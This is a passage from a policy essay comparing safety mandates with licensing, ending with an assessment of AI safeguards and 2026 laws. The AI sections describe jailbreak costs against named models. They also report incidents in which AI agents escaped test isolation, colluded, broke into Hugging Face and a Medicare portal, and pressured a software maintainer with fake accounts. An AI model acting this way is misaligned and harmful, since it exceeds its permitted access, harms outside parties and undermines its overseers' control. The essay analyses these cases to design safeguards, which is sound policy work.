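|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Physical security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

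The weaker checks did worst against attackers who targeted a particular person, and the same problem arises with safeguards against misuse of AI. The figures also cover only the attempts that Google could see. In 2021 Google turned on a second login step for more than 150 million people who had not chosen it, and the number of compromised accounts among them fell by half. That result is a better guide to the effect of a mandate, which also reaches people who would not have turned on the safeguard themselves.

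The closest thing to a measurement of how a legal mandate affects losses comes from payments. European law requires banks to make customers confirm most online payments with a second factor. The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority reported in 2024 that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party to the payment was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement may not apply. Payments abroad were probably riskier already, so the law cannot account for the whole difference.

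A mandate can also adapt if the legislator leaves the list of weaknesses open. Britain's password ban covers one weakness, and covering another will take new legislation or regulations. CISA says it updates its catalogue within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, and each addition creates a new deadline without a new rule. But a flaw must already have been exploited before CISA adds it. Sistany also points out that CISA publishes its ranking criteria, so an attacker can work out which flaws agencies are likely to leave until the next upgrade.

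## Which strategy has reduced harm more?

Safeguard mandates have the larger documented benefit. Simons and colleagues credited federal vehicle standards alone with saving 552,174 lives, and Kahane's broader total for vehicle safety equipment was 613,501. Nobody seems to have produced a comparable total for drug approval, aircraft certification or reactor licensing, partly because mandates reduce harms that already appear in official statistics, while licences mainly stop harms before they occur.

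### Why the totals can't be compared

American transport officials estimate the benefit of a new vehicle rule with a formula that Aiken and Brumbaugh (2023) set out in *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation*:

*benefit* = *target population* × *effectiveness* × *willingness to pay*

The target population is the number of people the hazard now kills or injures, which officials take from crash records. They use willingness to pay, based on what people would pay to reduce a small risk, to convert the deaths and injuries prevented into money. Aiken and Brumbaugh, economists at the Department of Transportation, point out that this approach works poorly for dangers that have not yet appeared in the records. In 1960 an American official using it would have estimated that thalidomide harmed no babies.

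Records show only part of the harm that licensing prevents. Companies never apply for FDA approval for about nine in ten of the drugs they test in people, according to FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017). The report describes 22 drugs, vaccines and devices that looked promising in mid-sized trials and then disappointed in large ones. In 14 cases the large trials did not confirm that the product worked, in one they did not confirm that it was safe, and in seven they confirmed neither. Two of the products made the problem they targeted more common.

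One of the 22 was brivanib, a drug for liver cancer. In the early trials, almost half of the patients had stable disease after treatment. In a later trial of more than 1,100 patients, those on brivanib lived a median of 9.5 months, compared with 9.9 months for those on the existing drug, and had more side effects. Nobody can estimate a total from such cases, because the FDA chose them as illustrations from a larger pool. An estimate would also require knowing how many patients would have taken each drug, and how many companies would have run the large trial if the law had not required it.

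Legislators also tend to choose licences where they fear a single disastrous failure. Flying and nuclear power cause few deaths, but licensing, mandated equipment and the industries' own fear of disaster may all have contributed. Because licences tend to cover riskier products, they can also look useless. For example, makers recalled fully approved medical devices more often than devices that had a lighter review. The losses from licensing are just as hard to see, so Peltzman had to use the years before the 1962 law to infer how many drugs were missing after it.

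Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, tried to measure both kinds of licensing error, delaying good drugs and approving harmful ones, in the same unit. They studied the period after 1992, when drug companies began paying fees for quicker reviews. By their estimate, earlier access to new drugs was worth 180,000 to 310,000 life-years (a life-year is one additional year of life for one person), while drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The gain is an economic value converted into life-years, so it is not a count of people saved.

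The estimate of the loss is probably much too low, because it relied on voluntary reports of side effects, which most doctors and patients never send. If 44 per cent of the 88,000 to 140,000 heart disease cases that David Graham's team attributed to rofecoxib were fatal and each death took away 16 years of life, as later calculations assumed, that drug alone caused the loss of between 620,000 and 990,000 life-years. A slower review might not have revealed the danger, but the harm from one wrongful approval can exceed years of gains from quicker decisions.

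### What it costs to save a year of life

A common scale has to include each measure's cost. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams et al., 1995) collected published analyses of 587 measures in the United States and calculated the net cost of each per life-year saved. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year, avoids $10 million in medical bills and saves 20 people who would each live another 40 years. It saves 800 life-years at a net cost of $40 million, or $50,000 per life-year. The study also discounted future years, as most economists do, but this example does not.

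Some measures saved more money than they cost, while the most expensive cost $99 billion per life-year. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Among the regulatory agencies, the medians were:

| Agency | Median cost per life-year saved (1993 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | $23,000 |
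| Consumer Product Safety Commission | $68,000 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $78,000 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | $88,000 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $7,600,000 |

Nearly all the regulatory measures behind these medians are mandates, or would have been if the agency had adopted them. The aviation agency also grants licences, but it appears in the table because of equipment rules, such as one for smoke detectors in aircraft lavatories. EPA's bans on asbestos products come closest to refused licences, but the products were already on sale and the agency had to justify each ban. The medical measures include treatments that had passed FDA review, but the figures describe the value of the treatment, not of the review. The ranking therefore compares mandates with one another and with medical care, and cannot be used to compare them with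 licences.

In a follow-up, Tengs and the risk analyst John Graham examined 185 measures with national data. The measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 life-years, according to a 1997 summary that Tengs wrote for the NCPA, an American think tank. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could have saved 1,230,000 life-years. The researchers estimated the difference at 60,200 lives a year, and Graham called it "statistical murder".

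In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, the legal scholar Heinzerling (2002) showed that much of this money had never been spent. EPA had put into effect only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up. Tengs told a Senate committee that the calculation assumed no implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures, so it must have treated at least 59 environmental rules that had been rejected or never proposed as if firms were paying for them. Tengs said experts thought some firms had adopted the controls anyway. Heinzerling found this implausible for controls that cost firms so much and brought them so little.

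EPA's median has the same weakness. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the 1995 list were controls on toxic substances, and no agency had adopted any of them. The list also included some measures several times because different analysts had studied them, and it ignored illnesses that did not kill. In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, Tengs disputed the criticisms and maintained that moving money to more cost-effective measures would save more lives. That is true in principle, but the 60,200 figure depends on money that regulators could not have moved.

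EPA does much better in more recent figures. According to Issues in Science and Technology (2026), an American policy magazine, a 2017 White House report found that 26 air pollution rules had brought benefits of $181 billion to $665 billion over a decade, at a cost of $42 billion to $50 billion, or roughly $4 to $16 in benefits for each dollar spent. The figures cover rules that EPA adopted and count illness as well as death. Aiken and Brumbaugh compared major rules from 2007 to 2016 and found that EPA's 39 rules had estimated benefits of $194 billion to $687 billion, compared with $22 billion to $41 billion for the Department of Transportation's 27.

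Part of that gap comes from the number of people who breathe polluted air, and part may come from the estimation methods. EPA's scientists use dose–response curves, which give the expected number of illnesses at each level of exposure, so they can estimate deaths without identifying each person who died. Similar curves linking test results to harm in use would help analysts estimate how much harm a licence prevents, but few products have them.

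No newer review seems to match the breadth of the 1995 one. OMB, the White House budget office, ranked 50 rules by cost per life saved in 1992, and about a decade later it ranked ten by cost per life-year. American agencies may now produce fewer such figures. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) report in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that the Trump administration has told agencies to cut back existing rules based on whether a statute requires them, without regard to benefits and costs. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* criticises a change in how EPA values the health benefits of cleaner air.

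### A simple model of both strategies

Since the historical totals can't settle the question, a small model can at least show what the answer depends on. The number of lives a mandate saves is:

*H* × *e* × *c* × *T*

*H* is the number of deaths a year if no product had the safeguard, *e* is the safeguard's effectiveness, *c* is the coverage that the rule adds, and *T* is how many years it adds that coverage. If some products already have the safeguard, recorded deaths understate *H* and need to be adjusted. With 900 recorded deaths, a quarter of products covered and an effectiveness of 40 per cent, *H* is 900 ÷ (1 − 0.25 × 0.4), or 1,000.

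The number of lives a licence saves, for each new product, is:

*p* × *D* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *g* × *w*

In this model, a product has probability *p* of being harmful, and a harmful product would kill *D* people. The licensing review stops a harmful product with probability *d*. A good product saves *g* lives a year, and the review delays it by *w* years. The model overstates the benefit of licensing because it leaves out good products that the authority wrongly refuses or that firms never submit.

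All the numbers in the next table are invented. Both cases cover ten years, in which firms launch 20 new products.

| | Common, moderate harm | Rare, catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year without the safeguard (*H*) | 1,000 | 2,000 on average |
| Effectiveness of the safeguard (*e*) | 40% | 5% |
| Added coverage (*c*) | 50 points | 50 points |
| Years of added coverage (*T*) | 10 | 10 |
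| **Lives saved by the mandate** | **2,000** | **500** |
| Chance that a product is harmful (*p*) | 10% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it is (*D*) | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that the review catches it (*d*) | 80% | 50% |
| Lives a good product saves each year (*g*) | 20 | 200 |
| Delay (*w*) | 6 months | 1 year |
| Net lives saved per product by the licence | −1 | 300 |
| **Lives saved by the licence, 20 products** | **−20** | **6,000** |

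The mandate is far better for the common harm. The licence causes slightly more deaths through delay than it prevents by stopping harmful products. It would prevent as many deaths as it causes if a harmful product killed about 113 people instead of 100, and would do as well as the mandate only if a harmful product killed about 1,360.

The licence does much better than the mandate against the catastrophic harm, and it breaks even when the chance of disaster is about 1 in 2,500 per product. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the licence leads to 3,000 additional deaths over the decade. The quality of the review matters just as much, because a review that catches fewer than one disaster in five does more harm than good. The mandate would match the licence if its safeguard were 60 per cent effective. The table's figure of 5 per cent is a guess, and any real figure would be too, because nobody can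 measure how well a safeguard prevents a disaster that has not happened.

The most likely outcome is different from these averages. There is a 98 per cent chance that none of the 20 products is harmful, in which case the delay from licensing causes about 4,000 deaths and prevents none, even though licensing was the right choice given the odds. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of disaster is below the break-even point, a regulator would need about 7,500 launches without one. An industry with few products can never build up such a record, so the regulator has to rely on engineering judgement about *p*.

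The model leaves out money, which can also affect health. James Broughel, an economist at the Mercatus Center, estimates that a rule costing more than about $99 million per life saved increases deaths overall, because the people who pay for it have less to spend on their own health and safety. By that estimate, requiring $500 million of tests for each product would cause about five deaths per product. Counting those deaths would make the licence for the common harm clearly worse, but would hardly affect the one for the catastrophic harm.

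### When each strategy works better

| | Favours a mandate | Favours a licence | A case that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A known hazard with a measured fix | A hazard that nobody has yet understood | Staged driving licences reduced a thoroughly documented harm |
| Reversibility | Harm stops soon after someone notices it | Harm is permanent or kills many people at once | Mandatory ground warnings prevented airliner crashes |
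| Number of makers | Many | Few | Twenty companies sell nearly all American cars, and mandates worked |
| Testing | A test of the safeguard is enough | A test must predict how the whole product behaves | The 737 MAX passed its certification |

Whether a fix is already known seems to matter most. Engineers could test the effects of seat belts, terrain warnings and child-resistant caps before the law required them, and in aviation this was enough to justify a mandate against a catastrophic harm. Air bags did worse at first because Congress required them before anyone knew how many children they would kill. Whether staged driving licences are an exception depends partly on definition, because the limits they put on beginners are in effect safeguards.

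Reversibility determines how large *D* is. If a product kills 50 people a year and the regulator takes two years to notice and withdraw it, *D* is 100. Halving the time to withdrawal halves *D* and weakens the case for a licence. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects become clear only once they are under way, when undoing them is costly, and ask when a regulator should promise not to reopen a decision. The evidence on rofecoxib also came late, but a company can stop selling a drug, while nobody can quickly undo a reactor meltdown.

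Some regulators can act only after a product goes on sale. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model this situation with fines, a budget for investigations and the power to ban a product without proof of harm. They conclude that the regulator should have that last power only when the expected harm is very large, because with smaller risks a regulator that cares about consumers and ignores firms' profits would use it too often. They also cite earlier work by Immordino and colleagues, who found that strict authorisation is best when harm is likely and the law caps fines. A small firm that could cause a disaster is a similar case, since it could not pay a fine that matched the damage.

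Licensing is harder when there are many makers. An authority can follow a handful of reactor builders closely, but it would struggle to review every maker of household goods. Having few makers does not by itself make licensing necessary, however. The United States does not require approval for new car models, although Europe does for the same companies' models.

Competition can weaken makers' checks on their own products. In the model by Figueroa and colleagues, a firm that spends more on looking for harm is less likely to win the market, so each competitor spends less than a monopolist would. Total spending can still be higher with several firms, particularly when luck largely decides which one wins. When the likely winner is easy to predict, the regulator has to do more of the checking.

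How well a licence prevents harm depends on the test behind it. The trials that the FDA required for heart stents were far more informative than the 50,000 test miles that California required for driverless cars. The 737 MAX is a counterexample to Figueroa and colleagues' claim that regulators can assess harm fairly easily in aerospace.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) compares authorisation with liability and with withdrawal after sale, and concludes that authorisation should be lenient wherever regulators use it. Robotaxis fit this conclusion, since the power to suspend a permit did more than the review before launch. The conclusion fits catastrophic harms poorly, because withdrawal comes too late. It also depends on someone tracking the product in use, which nobody did systematically for heart stents in Europe.

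### Does one strategy crowd out the other?

Huber's main worry was that strict licensing keeps people using older, more dangerous products. The United States banned the sweetener cyclamate and kept saccharin legal, while Canada did the opposite, so one of them had banned the safer product. By law, the FDA could approve a newer sweetener, aspartame, only if it found it safe in absolute terms, not just safer than saccharin. Huber proposed that a single agency regulate products that substitute for one another, such as all sources of electricity, and compare their risks. In the model, this substitution effect belongs in *g*, because a good product saves lives partly by replacing a worse one.

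Licences can also compete with mandates for staff and political attention, but the evidence for this is thin. The FDA's slow review of old drugs may be an example, although lawsuits and missing trials caused some of that delay. At NHTSA, recalls rather than licences crowded out the writing of standards.

In aviation, by contrast, licensing airlines makes it easier to enforce a mandate for new equipment. Licensing also supplies evidence for mandates, because trials before sale and mileage reports from permit holders give regulators measurements of harm and effectiveness that they would otherwise lack. The two strategies overlap, but neither makes the other useless. If a licence already stops half of the disasters in the second example, a mandated safeguard would still save 250 lives, instead of 500.

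The firms' own safety research is easier to crowd out. Figueroa and colleagues find that the fines, bans and investigation budgets that lead a regulator to make efficient decisions leave firms with no reason to look for harm early. When the regulator would allow a product whose risks are unknown, evidence of harm only brings a fine. When it would ban the product, evidence might win permission, but the maximum fine would take all the profit. Encouraging firms to investigate therefore means accepting some decisions that are too strict or too lenient. In the model, the firm's research and the regulator's substitute for each other when a product has little social value, and reinforce each other as its value rises.

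With the invented numbers, if setting up a licence for the rare catastrophe delayed the mandate for the common harm by a year, roughly 200 more people would die (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5). If the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, the licence would save an average of 600 lives a year, so the delay would be worthwhile. At 1 in 2,500, the licence would only break even, and nothing would offset the 200 deaths.

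## Which AI safeguards are mature enough to mandate?

A government can judge the maturity of AI safeguards by the same standard as car safeguards, which is whether their effects have been measured, their side effects are known, and several suppliers offer them. The main candidates for a mandate are filters that block help with weapons or cyberattacks, protection of model weights from theft, tests for dangerous capabilities, isolation of test environments, incident reporting, crisis responses in chatbots, marking of AI-made content, and screening of DNA orders.

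None of the eight fully meets that standard. No published study appears to show that any of them has reduced real-world harm, partly because the worst harms they guard against are too rare to produce a statistical trend. The evidence comes from tests, developers' own reports and a series of accidents in 2026.

### Filters for dangerous requests

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Some also add classifiers, which are separate programs that read the conversation and stop it if the model seems to be helping with a weapon or an attack. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past these protections, and a universal jailbreak works on most of the dangerous requests in a field.

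The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A check that uses little computing power screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check. The researchers ran the filter on live traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 per cent for the previous version. The previous version added 23 per cent to computing costs, and the reported savings imply that the new one adds about 1 per cent.

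Testers then spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the new filter. None of them found one technique that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and experts outside the paid test programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 models from many developers. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that its staff found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. But finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort in one leading model as in another released six months earlier. Filters therefore make misuse slower and harder but don't rule it out.

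The strength of the filters varies widely between companies. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports estimates of $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

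This gap is the best argument for a mandate. Seat belts in half of all cars deliver roughly half of their possible benefit, but strong filters on half of all leading models may deliver almost none, because an attacker can use one of the other models. In the earlier formula for adaptive attackers, the displaced share *d* approaches 1 when an equally capable, weakly protected model is easy to reach. Voluntary adoption by the most careful companies does little to reduce this displacement, but a rule covering all companies could.

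Filters also hinder legitimate work. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences, some toxins and some harmless.

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

If 1 in 100 sequences that a laboratory submitted were toxins, Opus 4.8 would refuse nearly nine harmless sequences for every toxin it refused. Anthropic's figure of 0.05 per cent is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology, so it is a poor measure of the burden on biologists. Computer security has a similar problem, because network defenders often ask the same questions as attackers.

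*Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) describes protections of this kind at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98 per cent of bioweapons requests. A refusal rate on a fixed list of requests is weaker evidence that safeguards work than testing by people who keep trying to get around them.

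### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers test new models with expert questions, laboratory problems and simulated attacks on computer networks, often using a version that does not refuse harmful requests. They compare the results with thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Testing does not directly protect anyone, but it can show that a model needs stronger filters or should not be released.

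The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared nine developers using evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published results of tests for biological or chemical risks. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral gave no details. Almost none of the nine had an independent review of its safety tests. None had tested the model that the institute examined in a human uplift trial, which measures whether people do a dangerous task better with the model's help.

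Even the leading companies find the tests hard to interpret. Anthropic wrote that it could not be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for helping produce known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their models solved nearly all of the standard hacking challenges, so those tests could no longer measure improvement. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, though it documented the changes. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were already using one model widely before outsiders finished testing it.

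Capability tests also have a dangerous side effect. Testing whether a model can break into computers means encouraging it to try, and in 2026 several models broke into real computers during such tests.

### Isolation of test environments

An isolated test environment has no connection to the internet or to computers outside the test. To verify the isolation, someone independently checks it before the test and watches for unexpected traffic while the test runs. The technique is standard in computer security, so any developer can use it. It raises few false alarms, but it makes some tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet.

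No developer appears to publish the share of its tests that run in verified isolation, or how often the isolation fails. Without the number of tests, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the known accidents.

### Protection of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters, so theft can undo other protections. Developers defend weights by encrypting them, restricting staff access and limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold them. In 2024 the research organisation RAND defined five security levels, from protection against amateurs (SL1) to the most capable states (SL5).

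*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that SL3 suits current models because criminals might steal weights and publish them. It also argues that only SL5 would assure safety, but that a careful company should not adopt it alone while less careful rivals race ahead. It reports Anthropic's claim to be highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies, though Anthropic's standard excludes some insiders.

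The exclusion matters more now that AI agents work inside the companies that build them. OpenAI said that in July 2026 five of its agents managed to run commands on the company's research computers and retrieve private grading code. They did not steal model weights, but an agent with that kind of access is more like an insider than an outside criminal.

Outsiders have no measure of how well any company's protection works, because a company that has had nothing stolen may never have faced a serious attack. The burden of protection is also hard to estimate, because much of it comes from slower research, as engineers wait for permission or work with less data.

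### Incident reporting

Incident reporting rules require a company to tell a regulator about a serious event within a fixed time. This can help in aviation, where investigators of one crash can find a fault in a whole fleet. AI reporting laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect. The paperwork should cost little, but a broad duty to report can produce many trivial reports and, as with software flaws, may discourage companies from looking for problems.

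### Crisis responses in chatbots

A chatbot with a crisis response recognises signs that a user may be thinking of suicide, gives contact details for a crisis service and avoids saying anything that could encourage self-harm. The need is large. In an AISI survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4 per cent did so daily. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people at 800 million weekly users.

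OpenAI also tested its models on difficult conversations about self-harm, and an updated model followed the company's guidelines in 91 per cent of them, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. Nobody has published evidence that such improvements prevent deaths. The Future of Life Institute notes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies, including one in which a family alleges that OpenAI weakened its safeguards over time.

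A mistaken referral does a user little harm, but people who keep receiving them may stop talking openly or move to another chatbot. Developers already introduce many changes in stages, so researchers could measure a safeguard's effect on harm by comparing users who receive it early with those who receive it later, as they did with seat belt laws.

### Marking AI-made content

A developer can hide a machine-readable signal in a picture, sound recording or text, or attach a signed record of where the file came from. People can then use software to identify it as AI-made. Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users rated marked and unmarked answers from Gemini about equally, based on almost 20 million answers, so marking does not seem to reduce quality.

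A marker helps only if it stays with the content and somebody displays it. In 2025 the publication Indicator posted 516 pieces of AI-made content on major platforms, and only about 30 per cent received a correct label. People can also choose tools that add no marker, and widespread labelling might make an unlabelled fake seem more trustworthy. The Future of Life Institute praises Google's watermark protection, but one company's markers cannot identify content made with another company's tools.

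### Screening DNA orders

Someone who used AI to design a dangerous organism or toxin would usually still need physical DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with lists of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. Staff then review suspicious orders, which takes time and money. Little public data exists on how often screening is wrong.

This safeguard works whichever AI model a customer used, which matters because there are too many biological AI tools to control individually. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,107 such tools in 76 countries. The analysis found no correlation between a tool's relevance to misuse and how easy it was to get, so developers had not systematically restricted access to the riskier ones.

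Screening programs can fall behind design tools. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that the programs had missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. After an update, they caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to remain dangerous. The researchers ran the test on computers and did not make the proteins.

An industry group whose members screen voluntarily has claimed to represent about 80 per cent of the market. As with filters, the remaining sellers matter far out of proportion to their market share. The United States has relied on conditions attached to federal research money, which do not bind privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise those conditions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also reports that weak enforcement and too little funding have hampered international efforts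 to write guidelines on biotechnology.

### What the law requires

A law can require a protective result, such as a car that stops before hitting a test dummy, or a document, such as a description of how a company manages risk. Most new AI laws mainly require documents.

| Law | In force | Documents | Protective results |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | The company must follow its own framework |
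| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | The company must follow its own framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | The company must follow its own framework |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Technical documentation and incident reports | The company must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and have adequate cybersecurity |
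| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | January 2026 | A published crisis protocol, annual reports from July 2027 | The chatbot must refer people at risk to a crisis service and remind minors to take breaks |

The three state laws on frontier models shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger to life. They set no standard for how well a filter must work or how securely a company must store its weights, so a company that promises little in its framework has little to comply with. Even so, the laws turn public promises into legal duties, which matters because, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

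*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, finds that modest bills mirroring existing company practice have become law, while stricter ones have failed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Legislators in California and New York also considered requiring outside evaluation but removed the provision. Illinois kept its requirement for independent audits, which makes its law the strictest of the three. But if a company's own framework is weak, an auditor could truthfully report that the company complied with it.

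The laws also leave out many models. In California and New York, the main duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI that list only three models above that level and about 15 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true number is probably higher, since developers publish little about how they train their newest models. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, and its AI Office can add a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

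American definitions of catastrophic risk generally start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that contributed to one suicide would therefore fall outside the frontier laws, and California covers that harm in SB 243. This law comes closest to a safeguard mandate because it bars companies from running a companion chatbot without a crisis protocol. It also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But it does not specify how reliably the chatbot must recognise someone at risk.

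The penalties differ widely. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the minimum revenue at which the law applies. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU Act states its duties broadly and leaves the details to a code of practice, which companies may sign to show how they comply. The code calls for outside evaluation, but a company can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Industry representatives argued that the call for outside evaluation went beyond the Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the group that drafted this part of the code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The Act also mandates a protective result by requiring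 providers to mark AI-made content in a machine-readable way, as far as is technically feasible.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that companies should have: internal controls on dangerous capabilities, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Companies should also ensure that their models do not enter other people's systems in unintended ways.

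The Accord created no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms similarly. In December the companies agreed to the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

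These commitments set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The companies also write their own minimum standards, so a company could meet every deadline without showing that any control works. The 2016 pledge on automatic braking was voluntary too, but it specified test results that outsiders could check. The Accord would be easier to check if the January standards included such results and the companies published them.

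### Which rules would have addressed the 2026 break-ins?

Several of the Accord's signatories had disclosed that their models entered outside systems during tests. The cases differ in ways that matter for regulation.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026. According to the company's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, staff told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Verified isolation would have prevented all four incidents by ensuring that the models had no internet connection.

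In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. A rule that only required companies to isolate their tests might not have helped, since OpenAI believed it had done so. The rule would also have to require someone to check the isolation against an agent that is actively trying to escape, and to monitor the test while it runs.

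AISI had its own accident that month, when a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI reported no resulting harm. Its staff had deliberately left internet access on and switched the cyber safeguards off, so a filter mandate would not have stopped the model, nor would an isolation rule with an exception for such tests. Requiring a person to approve any action that affects outsiders might have. When AISI repeated the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person, the model attacked just as often.

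An OpenAI agent also entered an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. Prompt reporting would have let officials start checking for damage about three months earlier, though it could not have prevented the intrusion.

Existing laws might not have required such a report. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury, catastrophic risk and models that deceive their developers, and Australia's prime minister described the direct effects of the Medicare breach as minor. The EU code asks developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, but that report goes to European officials. A more useful rule would require a developer to tell both its regulator and the victim whenever its model enters a system without permission, even if no one is harmed.

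These cases make isolation the clearest candidate for an early mandate. As with ground warning systems in aircraft, the safeguard could have prevented past accidents, including Anthropic's four incidents and, if someone had verified the isolation properly, probably the attack on Hugging Face. It also removes the main danger of requiring capability tests, which is that running more hacking tests without isolation could cause more break-ins.

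### What a rule could require now

The other safeguards are mature in part, so a regulator could mandate the part that has evidence behind it.

| Safeguard | A requirement that current evidence supports | What is not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons filters | Resist a standard set of known attacks, and publish the rate of false refusals | A guarantee against new attacks; strict limits on cybersecurity questions |
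| Protection of weights | Control staff access and limit outgoing data | Proof of protection against states |
| Capability tests | Test the version that goes on sale and publish the results | Reliable pass marks |
| Isolation | Have someone independent check for outside connections before and during tests | Rules for tests that need the internet |
| Incident reporting | Report every unauthorised entry into an outside system | Evidence on which reports help most |
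| Crisis responses | Refer people at risk, and publish test results | A required detection rate |
| Marking | Add a machine-readable marker | Dependable display by platforms |
| DNA screening | Screen every order and customer, and update the software | Dependable enforcement across borders |

Isolation deals with the testing accidents. Among the other safeguards, DNA screening and weapons filters have the best test evidence. FAR.AI has drafted a minimum standard for filters that uses only defences already running at one or more leading developers. The standard would be an ordinary safeguard mandate for the two companies that did well and closer to a technology-forcing rule for the others, although they would not have to invent anything.

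### Objections

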